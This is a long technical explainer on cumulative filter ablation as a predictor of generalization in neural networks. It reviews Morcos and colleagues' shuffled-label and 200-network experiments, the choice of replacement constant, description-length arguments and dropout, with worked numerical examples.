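# Cumulative filter ablation and generalization error in neural networks

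## What filters are and how the ablation curve is measured

Cumulative filter ablation tests how much a trained neural network depends on its individual parts. An experimenter switches off a growing share of the filters, the small pattern detectors inside an image-recognition network, and records accuracy at each stage. The ablation curve plots accuracy against the share of filters removed. The method drew attention when Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, reported that networks that had memorized their training data lost accuracy faster than networks that generalized, meaning they also did well on new examples. This suggested that the curve could help estimate a network's performance on new data without requiring any, though later researchers have disagreed about how far to trust it.

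### Filters, feature maps and units

A neural network passes numbers through a stack of layers. In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a learned weight, adds the products and a learned constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The usual function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation.

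A filter in a convolutional layer is a small block of weights, often 3 positions high and 3 wide. The layer slides the filter over the input and, at each position, computes a weighted sum of the patch it covers. After the nonlinearity, the results form a grid called the filter's feature map for that image. For example, a filter for vertical edges produces large values wherever the image has a vertical edge.

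A "3 by 3" filter has more than nine weights because it covers all the feature maps of the layer below. Morcos and colleagues trained an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A filter in the network's first layer covers three colour channels and has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, while one in the last layer covers 512 feature maps and has 4,608. The network has 2,816 filters in all.

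Ablating a filter means fixing its whole feature map to a constant, usually zero, for every image, so that the map no longer carries information about the input. Morcos and colleagues use "unit" for the smallest part they ablate, which is a single neuron in a fully connected layer or a whole feature map in a convolutional layer.

### Why generalization needed explaining

Researchers train a classifier on one set of labelled examples and test it on another set from the same source. Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the share of test examples it gets wrong. Researchers mainly want to know the generalization error, which is the error rate on new data from that source, and they usually estimate it with the test error. The generalization gap is test error minus training error. A network with 2% training error and 12% test error has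 a generalization error of about 12% and a gap of 10 points.

The term "generalization error" is used inconsistently. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) uses it for the difference between test error and training error, rather than for test error itself. The two are equal when training error is zero. Training error was zero or nearly zero in most of the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, so the inconsistency matters little there.

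Those experiments challenged an older explanation of why learning works. A model with few adjustable parameters cannot fit arbitrary data, so if it fits the training set, it has probably found a real pattern. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, but the explanation could still apply to them if training only ever reached a small, well-behaved subset of the functions they can represent. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "airplane". Nothing in the pictures predicts such labels, so a network can get them right only by memorizing each example.

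They trained a small version of the Inception architecture, with 1,649,402 weights, on 50,000 images and kept the training settings unchanged. On random labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, which is chance level for ten classes. On the true labels, without explicit regularization (methods such as weight decay that push training towards simpler solutions), the same architecture also reached 100% on the training set, and 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of 1.2 million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

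*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label result undermines the older account. If training could reach only a simple class of functions, the gap between training and test error would have to be small. Random labels force test error up, so training error would have to rise too, but it stayed near zero. A network doesn't need to be especially large to fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples with *d* input numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth as many as their Inception network had.

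Two networks can therefore share an architecture, a training method and a perfect training score, even though one generalizes and the other cannot. The difference lies in the particular weights that training produced. A later republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, argues that no proposed measure of generalization can be good if it takes the same value on natural and randomized data. This rules out a count of weights, but an ablation curve could pass the test because it depends on the trained weights.

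### The procedure

Researchers were removing filters in growing numbers before anyone linked the practice to generalization. In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) tested how well AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, tolerates internal damage of the kind faulty hardware might cause. In each "node knockout" run, they randomly chose a share of the filters in one layer and set the weights and biases leading into them to zero. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. The intact network scored 0.791 on this measure, compared with 0.005 for chance.

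Averaged over three to five random draws, the network's accuracy fell almost linearly as more filters were removed from convolutional layers 2 to 5. It was much more sensitive to removals from the first layer, where removing 30% of the filters reduced accuracy by over 70% of its original value, and removing half reduced it by over 95%.

Morcos and colleagues credit this work and bring generalization into it. Their procedure runs as follows.

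1. Train the network, then freeze it. No weight changes after this point.
2. Choose the layers. They ablated all hidden units in a small fully connected network for MNIST (handwritten digits), but only the feature maps of the last three layers in the CIFAR-10 network and in a 50-layer network for ImageNet.
3. Put the units of those layers in a random order.
4. Fix the first few units in the order to zero, run the data through the network and record the accuracy.
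5. Fix further units to zero, keep the earlier ones at zero, and measure again. Go on until no unit is left.
6. Repeat with fresh random orders (they used ten) and average the accuracies at each fraction.
7. Compute the area under the averaged curve, the ablation AUC.

Step 6 repeats the process because a single random order might happen to ablate important units early or late. Some experimenters sort the units by a score instead of shuffling them, which measures something different.

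Step 4 does not specify which data to use. Morcos and colleagues used the training set. Training accuracy starts near 1 and ends at chance for every network in the comparison, so the curves differ only in between. On test data, the curve would be flat for networks trained on random labels, because their accuracy is at chance before ablation begins. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, used only true labels and measured performance on test data, which suited their purpose of finding out which neurons matter. Test data would be a poor choice for comparing how well networks generalize, since a network that generalizes badly starts its test curve lower, and the area under the curve would partly measure test error.

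Studies also differ in whether they ablate a filter through its weights or its activations. Cheney and colleagues zeroed weights, while Morcos and colleagues insist on fixing activations. In AlexNet, setting either to zero has the same effect, because a filter with zero weights and bias outputs zero, and ReLU leaves zero unchanged. Many later networks put batch normalization, which rescales each feature map and adds a learned offset, between the filter and the ReLU. *Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022) points out that a zero map may not stay zero after batch normalization unless one zeroes the offset too. Fixing the activation itself avoids this problem.

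### The area, with an invented example

Write *f*₀ = 0, *f*₁, …, *f*ₘ = 1 for the fractions removed and *a*₀, …, *a*ₘ for the averaged accuracies. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the strips underneath:

AUC = Σ (*f*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ₋₁) × (*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ) / 2, summed over *i* = 1, …, *m*

Suppose two ten-class networks, both perfect on their training data, give these averages.

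| Units removed | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 60% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each strip is 0.2 wide. The first strip for network A has area 0.2 × (1.00 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.198, and the other four have areas 0.193, 0.180, 0.135 and 0.060, for a total of 0.766. The strips for network B have areas 0.180, 0.125, 0.065, 0.032 and 0.022, which add up to 0.424, so A is more robust than B.

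With chance at 0.10 and this spacing, the scale runs from 0.19 to 0.91 rather than from 0 to 1. A network that collapsed at the first step would score 0.19, and one that stayed perfect until the last step would score 0.91. The area also doesn't capture the shape of the curve, so readers who care about the shape have to look at the curve itself. For example, a network that declines in a straight line from 1.00 to 0.10 scores 0.55, as does one that stays at 1.00 until 40% of its units are gone and is at chance by 60%.

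Measuring the curve for ten orders on this grid takes only 42 runs through the data, because the two end points do not depend on the order. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a sparser grid, or even a single ablation point, might be enough for routine use.

### Two practices with similar names

Pruning also removes units, but the aim is a smaller network, and it commonly ends with further training so that the remaining weights can compensate for the loss. In *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) removed half the neurons in the fully connected blocks of DeiT-Base, an image classifier with 81.73% accuracy on ImageNet. When they picked the neurons by the size of their weights, accuracy dropped to 0.37%, then recovered to 78.88% after ten more passes through the training data. An ablation curve records accuracy before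 any retraining, while pruning researchers are usually more interested in accuracy afterward.

Berisha and colleagues also include an "ablation study" in the sense most common in machine learning papers. To justify each part of their method, they remove one part at a time and report how much worse the result is. This kind of study removes parts of a method's design, whereas cumulative ablation removes parts of a single trained network.

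### Zero, the mean, or another constant

Ablation requires a constant, and it need not be zero. To see what the choice does, take a neuron *j* with activation *a*ⱼ that feeds a neuron *k* in the next layer through the weight *w*ⱼₖ. Neuron *k* computes

*b*ₖ + *w*ⱼₖ*a*ⱼ + (contributions from all the other neurons).

Fixing *a*ⱼ at a constant *c* turns the middle term into *w*ⱼₖ*c*, which is the same for every input. Deleting neuron *j* and changing the bias of *k* from *b*ₖ to *b*ₖ + *w*ⱼₖ*c* would give the same network output. Amjad and colleagues state this equivalence in a footnote. Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, calls this replacement bias propagation and uses it to remove units whose output hardly varies, with almost no effect on the network. When *c* = 0, the biases don't change. For a feature map fixed at *c*, the bias shifts by *c* times the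 sum of the next filter's weights on that map, at least away from the image borders.

Setting a filter's output to any constant therefore destroys the same information. The constants differ in how they shift the next layer's biases, and these shifts accumulate as more of the filters are ablated.

In theory, a unit's mean activation looks like the best constant to replace it with. If the unit has mean μ and variance σ², replacing it by *c* causes an average squared error of σ² + (μ − *c*)², which is smallest at *c* = μ. Berisha and colleagues reason this way, and using the mean helped in their setting. When they removed the half of DeiT-Base's fully connected neurons with the lowest variance, accuracy before retraining was 66.40% with the means moved into the biases and 26.04% without them.

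Morcos and colleagues found that ablation to zero did significantly less damage to their CIFAR-10 networks than ablation to the mean, which they computed separately for each position in a feature map. They used zero in all their other experiments. They do not explain the result, though they remark that a constant far outside a unit's usual range would probably do drastic harm. The mean can also be a value the unit never produces. For example, a ReLU unit that outputs 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest has a mean of 1. Replacing its output with the mean gives a lower mean squared error than replacing it with zero (9 versus 10), but the next layer was trained on inputs of 0 and 10, never 1. This is a guess at the mechanism, and nobody seems to have tested it on those networks.

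*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that the mean is the best constant to replace a unit with if the effects of small changes in the unit cancel out over the data and the loss curves equally for every example. There is no reason to expect either condition to hold under heavy ablation, so another constant may work better.

Amjad and colleagues tried the comparison in fully connected networks and could not reproduce a general advantage for zero. In ReLU networks trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, zero was better, with large effects in the second hidden layer. In networks trained with weight decay the results were mixed, and the mean sometimes left the network more robust. The result also depended on the activation function, the layer and the order of removal. They chose zero, partly because the difference in the first layer was very small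 and partly to keep their results comparable with those of Morcos and colleagues.

Most later work on the question concerns language models, where researchers ablate attention heads (components that move information between words) as well as neurons. Probably the most useful analysis is Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), which separates two ways a replacement value can do harm. The first is deletion, which removes information about the input. The second, which they call spoofing, happens when the inserted value makes the rest of the network treat the input as a different one, or puts later layers into states that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the network needed the component.

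To fix this, they search for the constant that minimizes the loss of the ablated model. No replacement that ignores the input can do better, since the expected loss under a random replacement is an average of the losses under constants, and the best constant does at least as well as that average. They tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model, with a task in which it completes a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the rise in loss under the optimal constant was 11.1% of the rise under zero ablation and 33.0% of the rise under mean ablation, so most of the apparent importance under zero ablation was spoofing.

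Components in these models write into a shared running total. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) attributes the harshness of zero ablation to this, because removing even an irrelevant component's usual contribution can disrupt later layers. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) still uses zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test, because mean ablation often failed to separate one group of attention heads from another. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) prefers zero ablation because mean ablation gave more variable results.

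How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the question. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reached the same conclusion about which neurons serve which kind of task with zero, mean and input-specific replacements. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ablating heads one at a time to find backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, scored 0.603 with zero replacement and 0.753 with mean replacement.

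Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. At +1 a component carries its normal signal about the right answer, at 0 it carries none, and at −1 it carries the signal for the opposite answer. The positions of zero and mean ablation on this scale vary from prompt to prompt, so an experimenter who uses either does not control how much signal it removes.

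None of this transfers directly to ReLU image networks, where zero is an ordinary activation. But Li and Janson's distinction matters when comparing any two curves. If network B's curve falls faster than network A's under zero ablation, B may rely on more of its units, or the shifted biases may do more harm in B. Repeating the measurement with activations set to their mean or an optimized constant, instead of zero, would help distinguish these explanations.

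## Networks trained on shuffled labels

Morcos and colleagues began with networks that had to memorize training labels. Like Zhang and colleagues, they randomized the labels. They shuffled a chosen fraction among the images, so each class kept the same number of labels. They trained three kinds of network on the original labels and on data with different fractions shuffled, then compared the ablation curves.

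| Network | Data | Units ablated | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 512 neurons | MNIST | All 1,024 hidden neurons | 640 passes through the data |
| 11-layer convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | The 1,536 feature maps of the last three layers | 100 passes |
| 50-layer residual network, in which each block adds its output to its input | ImageNet | Feature maps of the last three layers | 200,000 weight updates |

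For ImageNet, an answer counted as correct if the label was among the network's five best guesses. The networks were trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of showing a network altered copies of each image, because the copies would have made the training set too large to memorize.

Some shuffled labels are correct by chance. With ten equally common classes, about a tenth of them are, so shuffling 50% of the labels makes about 45% of all labels wrong. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) explains why excluding the correct ones from the shuffled labels would be a mistake. If shuffled labels were always wrong, a shuffled label of "cat" would indicate that the picture does not show a cat. A network could use that information, so memorization would no longer be the only way to fit the labels.

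Late layers are a reasonable place to look for memorization. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every ImageNet picture an arbitrary extra label, then trained small add-on layers to predict it from the activations of an image classifier that learned only the true labels. An add-on after the first block got almost none of the extra labels right, while one at the end of the network got about 70%. Information that identifies individual training images is therefore easiest to extract late in the network, at least in that architecture. But an experiment limited to the last three layers can't show how earlier layers would respond.

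### The result and its exception

On all three datasets, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost training accuracy significantly faster as filters were removed than those trained on true labels, when results were averaged over ten random orders of removal.

However, the curves were not always in order of the fraction of labels shuffled. If sensitivity to ablation measured only the amount of memorization, more shuffling should always have produced a steeper fall. Morcos and colleagues do not explain the exceptions. They may come from variation between training runs, which the error bars do not show because they cover the ten orders of removal, not repeated training. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks which perfectly memorize the same random labels still give substantially different answers on new images, so their ablation curves could well differ too. Without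 several networks per fraction, it is hard to know how much weight to give two curves that are out of order.

*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), a summary for general readers, states as a rule that networks which generalize better are "harder to break". The shuffled-label experiment alone does not support a rule that broad, because the networks differed in their training data as well as in how well they generalized. Morcos and colleagues therefore also compared 200 networks trained on the same correct labels.

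### Adding noise instead of removing units

Ablation disturbs one unit at a time. If we picture the activations of a layer as a point in a space with one axis per unit, each ablation moves the point along an axis. A network might be robust to such moves and fragile to others, so Morcos and colleagues also disturbed all the units at once. They replaced each activation *a*ⱼ with

*a*ⱼ + *ε*ⱼ, where *ε*ⱼ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance *s* × *σ*ⱼ²

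Here *σ*ⱼ² is the variance of unit *j* over the training set, and *s* is a noise level that they raised step by step. Units differ a lot in variance, so without this scaling, the same amount of noise could overwhelm the signal of one unit and barely affect another.

They ran this test ten times on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and the networks trained on shuffled labels were again more sensitive, this time "substantially and consistently". The test also partly addresses the concern that setting units to zero harms the network by shifting the next layer's biases. Noise with a mean of zero adds no constant offset to the next layer's sums, so such an offset cannot fully explain why memorizing networks do worse.

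Another possible explanation for the fast drop in accuracy under ablation is that memorizing networks are fragile to almost any disturbance. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) searched for a slightly altered copy of each validation image that would change the network's answer. Each pixel could change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. They found such copies for many more images when the network had learned random labels than when it had learned real ones, which means that more of the images were close to a boundary between classes. If the same is true of training images, even a small disturbance inside the network would push many of them across a boundary, and the ablation curve would fall quickly regardless of how many units the network used.

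### The argument from description length

Morcos and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call a rough intuition. A network that memorizes has a longer minimal description than one that finds the structure in the data, so it should use more of its capacity and therefore more single directions. A random disturbance is then more likely to affect a direction the network depends on. They assume in a footnote that the memorizing network uses a non-negligible fraction of its capacity.

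The claim about description length is sound, at least for fully shuffled labels. Suppose Alice wants to send the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 to Bob, who already has the images. With no model, each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, for a total of about 166,000 bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, reduced this to 45,300 bits for the true labels. In their scheme, Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, she and Bob train identical networks on everything sent so far, and she uses the network's predictions to encode the next block in fewer bits. At the end, Bob has all the labels and can train the final network himself, so Alice needs no extra bits to send it. On MNIST, the same method reduced 199,000 bits to 4,100.

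Random labels do not allow this. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) gives a short proof by counting. There are 2ᴺ strings of *N* bits but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻ᶜ⁺¹ messages of *N* − *c* bits or less, so at most a fraction 2⁻ᶜ⁺¹ of random strings can be shortened by *c* bits. A network that fits the labels, together with whatever is needed to correct its predictions, is itself a message from which Bob can recover them. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − *δ* over the random labels,

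bits for the network ≥ *N* − (bits for corrections) − log₂(1/*δ*) − 2

For CIFAR-10, a network that fits fully random labels with complete confidence needs no corrections. With *δ* = 0.001, the last two terms come to about 12 bits, so the network must take about 166,000 bits to describe, given the images and the architecture. This is over three and a half times as many bits as Blier and Ollivier needed to encode the true labels and the network together.

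More recent work suggests that description length also matters among networks trained on correct labels. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes the code length needed to send the labels block by block and subtracts the code length needed to encode them with the final network. It treats the difference as the code length of the network itself. Across 540 CIFAR-10 networks, this difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap. The paper's theorem relating the difference to description length needs a condition that can fail under strong memorization, so it is less useful for shuffled labels, but the counting proof already covers that case.

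The inference from a long description to more directions in use is much weaker, because a network can have a short description without having many idle parts. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds* describes one CIFAR-10 network in 1.2 kilobytes. Training starts from random weights that the receiver can regenerate and moves them only along 3,500 random directions, so the sender has to transmit just 3,500 coarsely rounded numbers. A random direction generally involves all the weights, so the network can use every one of them and still have a very short description. When the researchers compressed by deleting weights instead, accuracy dropped so much that they stopped at 52.1% deleted, and the description took 57.8 kilobytes.

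### The missing premise

Suppose that memorizing networks do use more filters. For example, of two networks with 100 filters each, the generalizing one might use 10 and the memorizing one 60. Removing one filter at random would then hit a used filter with probability 0.1 in the generalizing network and 0.6 in the memorizing one. Morcos and colleagues make the same argument up to this point.

But a hit in the first network destroys a tenth of what it uses, and a hit in the second destroys only a sixtieth. The expected loss is 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01 in one and 0.6 × 1/60 = 0.01 in the other. Removing ten filters takes away one used filter out of 10 on average, or six out of 60, which is again a tenth in both. The same holds at every point of the curve: removing a random share of all the filters removes, on average, that share of the used ones. If accuracy falls in proportion to the used filters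 lost, the two curves are identical. (This depends on the random order, and a later experiment that removed the most active filters first found the ranking reversed.)

The networks differ in spread, which the average does not show. After ten removals, the network that uses 10 filters has lost none of them in about 33% of orders, while the network that uses 60 has lost none in about one order in 20,000. If losing any used filter made a network fail, the generalizing network would survive longer. But by 20 removals it would be intact in fewer than 10% of orders, so this difference could not produce a curve that stays high while a large share of the filters is removed.

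Such a curve requires the generalizing network's filters to be redundant. Suppose a network computes each feature in *m* separate filters and loses the feature only when all *m* are removed. If a fraction *f* of a large network's filters is removed at random, each feature is lost with probability about *f*ᵐ. With half the filters removed, a network with one copy of each feature loses half its features, one with three copies loses an eighth, and one with five copies loses about 3%.

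This changes the argument quite a bit. A network with three copies of each of 10 features uses 30 filters, so it is robust because it uses more filters than it needs. Description length could still play a part, since a copy takes few extra bits to describe and a network with little to store has room for many copies. A memorizing network that needs 60 of its 100 filters has no room for a second copy of everything. I think this version is more plausible than the original, but it depends on a fact about generalizing networks that doesn't follow from the description-length argument.

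In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) trained wide networks on correct labels, then kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer and set the rest to zero, without retraining. On CIFAR-10, about 100 of the 512 neurons were enough to keep training accuracy at almost 100%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, about 200 of 1,024 were enough. Any two subsets above that size carried nearly the same information and differed only by small, independent noise, so the networks had developed redundancy without dropout.

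The redundancy appeared only in networks that were trained with weight decay and reached zero training error. Doimo and colleagues found no such redundancy on ImageNet, where even the widest network still misclassified about 8% of its training images. Morcos and colleagues did find a difference between true and shuffled labels on ImageNet, so either their network had some weaker form of redundancy or something else caused the difference.

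### Dropout and the copying account

Dropout trains a network with units missing, which could reduce its reliance on single units, but Morcos and colleagues expected the protection to be limited. A memorizing network with enough capacity could copy the information in one direction to several others, but training would encourage only as many copies as the network needed to withstand the dropout rate in use. Once the fraction of units removed exceeded that rate, the network should be as fragile as before.

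In a test of dropout on MNIST, larger networks with 2,048 neurons in each hidden layer were trained for 5,000 passes instead of 640. The dropout rates were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the labels were either all true or all shuffled. Both kinds of network lost very little training accuracy until the fraction of neurons removed reached the dropout rate. Soon after that, accuracy began to collapse in the networks trained on shuffled labels but fell much less in those trained on true labels. Among the networks trained on true labels, the dropout rate made little difference to how accuracy changed as more neurons were removed.

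A small calculation shows how copying could produce this pattern. Suppose a network trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 keeps three copies of each stored piece of information. A given piece is then missing in one training step in a thousand. Suppose also that recalling the label of one training image takes 20 such pieces and fails if any is missing. These invented numbers give the following chances of survival.

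| Units ablated | One piece survives | All 20 pieces survive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.992 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 0.973 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.875 | 0.07 |

Ablating a fraction of filters equal to the dropout rate barely harms the network, but ablating five times that fraction removes nearly all of its performance. A network trained with a higher dropout rate would need more copies, so its performance would fall only after more filters were ablated, as in the experiment.

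The account fits the curves, but Morcos and colleagues did not check whether the networks contain the copies. It also doesn't explain the results for networks trained on true labels. If dropout encourages only the minimum number of copies, those networks should also have become fragile once ablation exceeded the dropout rate, unless their redundancy has another source. One possible source is the redundancy that Doimo and colleagues found without dropout, though nobody seems to have checked for it in these MNIST networks.

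### Does dropout prevent memorization?

Arpit and colleagues had reported a year earlier that dropout hinders memorization. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones, using several regularizers at many strengths, and looked for settings that lowered training accuracy on the random labels without lowering validation accuracy on the real data. Dropout did this best, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading images to the training data. Morcos and colleagues similarly found that, with shuffled labels, their dropout networks took longer to train and reached worse solutions at higher dropout rates.

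Dropout can hinder memorization without preventing it. *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that networks with a dropout rate of 0.5 on their fully connected layers could still fit random labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Arpit and colleagues mostly describe the effect as slower memorization. This is compatible with the copying account, under which dropout makes each memorized example harder to store, but a large network that trains for long enough can still memorize them.

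So dropout can reduce how much a network memorizes without making what it still memorizes robust to ablation. Training accuracy on random labels shows the reduction, while the lack of robustness appears in the part of the ablation curve beyond the dropout rate. In a network trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, stopping the ablation at 10% would reveal almost no difference between memorization and generalization.

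Reducing memorization does not always improve generalization. Becker and colleagues confirmed that dropout lowers their measure of memorization, then penalized memorization directly during training. This raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100. They suspect that CIFAR-100 has too few examples of some kinds of image for a network to learn a reliable pattern, so the network does best by memorizing those examples. In such a case, one network could memorize more than another and also generalize better, which cannot happen when the labels are fully shuffled.

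## Two hundred networks trained on the same correct labels

We can learn little about ordinary training from the shuffled-label experiment, because nobody trains a network on shuffled labels for practical use. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) cite random labels as an artificial way to produce networks of varying quality, and warn that conclusions about such networks may not apply to typical ones. A more useful test is whether ablation can distinguish networks that all learned from correct labels but differ in how well they perform on new images.

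Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with its original labels. The networks differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training images, and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The researchers varied the learning rate to make sure that some networks generalized better than others, according to a footnote.

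The five networks with the lowest generalization error were more robust to ablation than the five with the highest. The error bars include variation between networks and across ten random removal orders for each network. This comparison is therefore better supported than the one between true and shuffled labels, where the error bars included only variation across removal orders.

After comparing ten networks from the extremes, Morcos and colleagues plotted ablation AUC against generalization error for all 200. Networks with higher error tended to have lower AUC, but the points fell into clusters, as if networks switched abruptly from one level of robustness to another. The researchers caution that this apparent "regime shift" may only mean that training found a limited set of solutions, with few in between. They also report a negative correlation within clusters, such as the one with low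 error and high AUC, but give no coefficient.

Clusters can make a correlation look more informative than it is. Suppose 100 networks were robust with low error, the other 100 were fragile with high error, and AUC was unrelated to error within each group. Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the values and runs from −1 to 1, would still be about −0.75 across all 200, but it would reflect only the difference between the two groups. The correlation within clusters is therefore better evidence that AUC tracks generalization, and it would be useful to know how strong it was.

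### Could the learning rate explain both?

Jiang and colleagues describe two ways a training setting can create a correlation like this. The setting might change the measure, which might in turn improve generalization. Or the setting might change the measure and generalization separately, in which case the measure would predict generalization only while that setting is the main thing that varies. The experimenters deliberately varied only one setting across the 200 networks, the learning rate.

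The learning rate can affect generalization. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and got test errors ranging from 12% to 35%, depending on the learning rate and when they lowered it. At a high learning rate, updates overshoot and the training loss stops falling for a while. During this time, the updates stay noisy because each uses only a few examples. The researchers conjecture that this noise shrinks whatever the network does not need to fit the data, until only a few distinct features are active on any one image. A wide layer with few distinct features might have room for duplicates, and this redundancy could keep an ablation curve high, though that last step is speculative.

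There is also a theoretical link to robustness. Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues (2021), in *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, study the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each update. A high ratio can give the weights a heavy-tailed distribution:

P(weight ≥ *x*) ≈ *c* × *x*^(−α) for large *x*, with 0 < α < 2

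A few very large weights then account for most of the weights' total size. If the weights are also independent of one another, as theory suggests for some very wide networks, the relative error from deleting the small ones becomes arbitrarily small as the network grows. The researchers prove similar results for deleting whole neurons, and their bounds on generalization error are lower for networks that compress better.

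Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, measured both quantities in the same networks. In most experiments, they trained each network at a constant learning rate until it fitted its training data perfectly. They then pruned from 10% to 90% of its neurons or filters, in steps of 10 percentage points, and averaged the share of test accuracy that remained.

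One of their datasets was Corrupted CIFAR-10, in which the type of visual corruption in an image usually matches its class during training but not during testing. With learning rates from 0.001 to 0.5, an 18-layer residual network had test accuracies from 35.2% to 47.8%, and the share of its accuracy that it kept after pruning ranged from 0.267 to 0.803. Both tended to increase with the learning rate, as they did on ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour is a similarly misleading clue, changing only the batch size produced test accuracies from 68.4% to 90.3% and shares kept from 0.253 to 0.661.

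These results make a common cause plausible, but pruning aims to remove the parts that matter least, whereas random ablation removes filters regardless of their importance. If almost everything important in a network is in a tenth of its filters, the network is easy to prune. But removing half its filters at random would destroy about half of that tenth, so its ablation curve could still fall quickly.

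The same experiments also show how a robustness measure can fail when different training settings vary. One task paired each photograph with a handwritten digit as a misleading clue. Networks trained with ASAM, a method designed to find solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights, kept up to 0.769 of their accuracy after pruning, but their test accuracy never exceeded 34.1%. Varying the learning rate instead gave test accuracies of up to 47.5%, with no more than 0.690 kept. Ranking all these settings by robustness to pruning would therefore put one with at most 34.1% accuracy above one with 47.5%. However, this task requires a harder kind of generalization than the 200-network experiment, because its test images differ systematically from the training images.

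Something similar happened with sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Morcos and colleagues thought their result fit earlier work linking low sharpness to good generalization. But Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) found in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that sharpness correlated more with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization. A higher learning rate went with better generalization in some setups and worse in others. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative.

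One way to control for training settings is to compare networks that differ in only one of them. Jiang and colleagues did this with more than 10,000 convolutional networks, computing a rank correlation within each group of such networks and averaging the correlations. To show why this matters, they imagine a measure that captures a network's depth perfectly and is otherwise random. Its ordinary rank correlation with the generalization gap would be 0.362, but its average correlation within groups would be only 0.11.

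For the 200 networks, the obvious check would be to compare AUC with error among networks that had the same learning rate. Morcos and colleagues do not report this. The correlation within clusters is the closest substitute, but networks in one cluster could still have had different learning rates. (A later test of weight pruning covered 324 networks.)

### Choosing a model without a validation set

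Researchers usually hold back some labelled examples as a validation set, which they use to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. If they could use AUC instead, they could train on all their labelled data. Morcos and colleagues tried using AUC for both decisions.

The first was early stopping, which means ending training before a network starts to overfit. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, AUC began to drop when training loss and test loss began to diverge, so someone could have used AUC alone to decide roughly when to stop. AUC and test loss also had a Spearman correlation of −0.728 during training. According to the figure caption, this number comes from a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, although the main text reads as if it came from the MNIST network.

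A correlation over one training run is weaker evidence than the same correlation across separate networks. Test loss usually rises for a long time once overfitting begins, and any measure that falls steadily over that period will be strongly correlated with test loss, even if the two are unconnected. The matching turning points on MNIST are more convincing, but they come from a single run. Other researchers later compared ablation with a measure based on matrix factorization.

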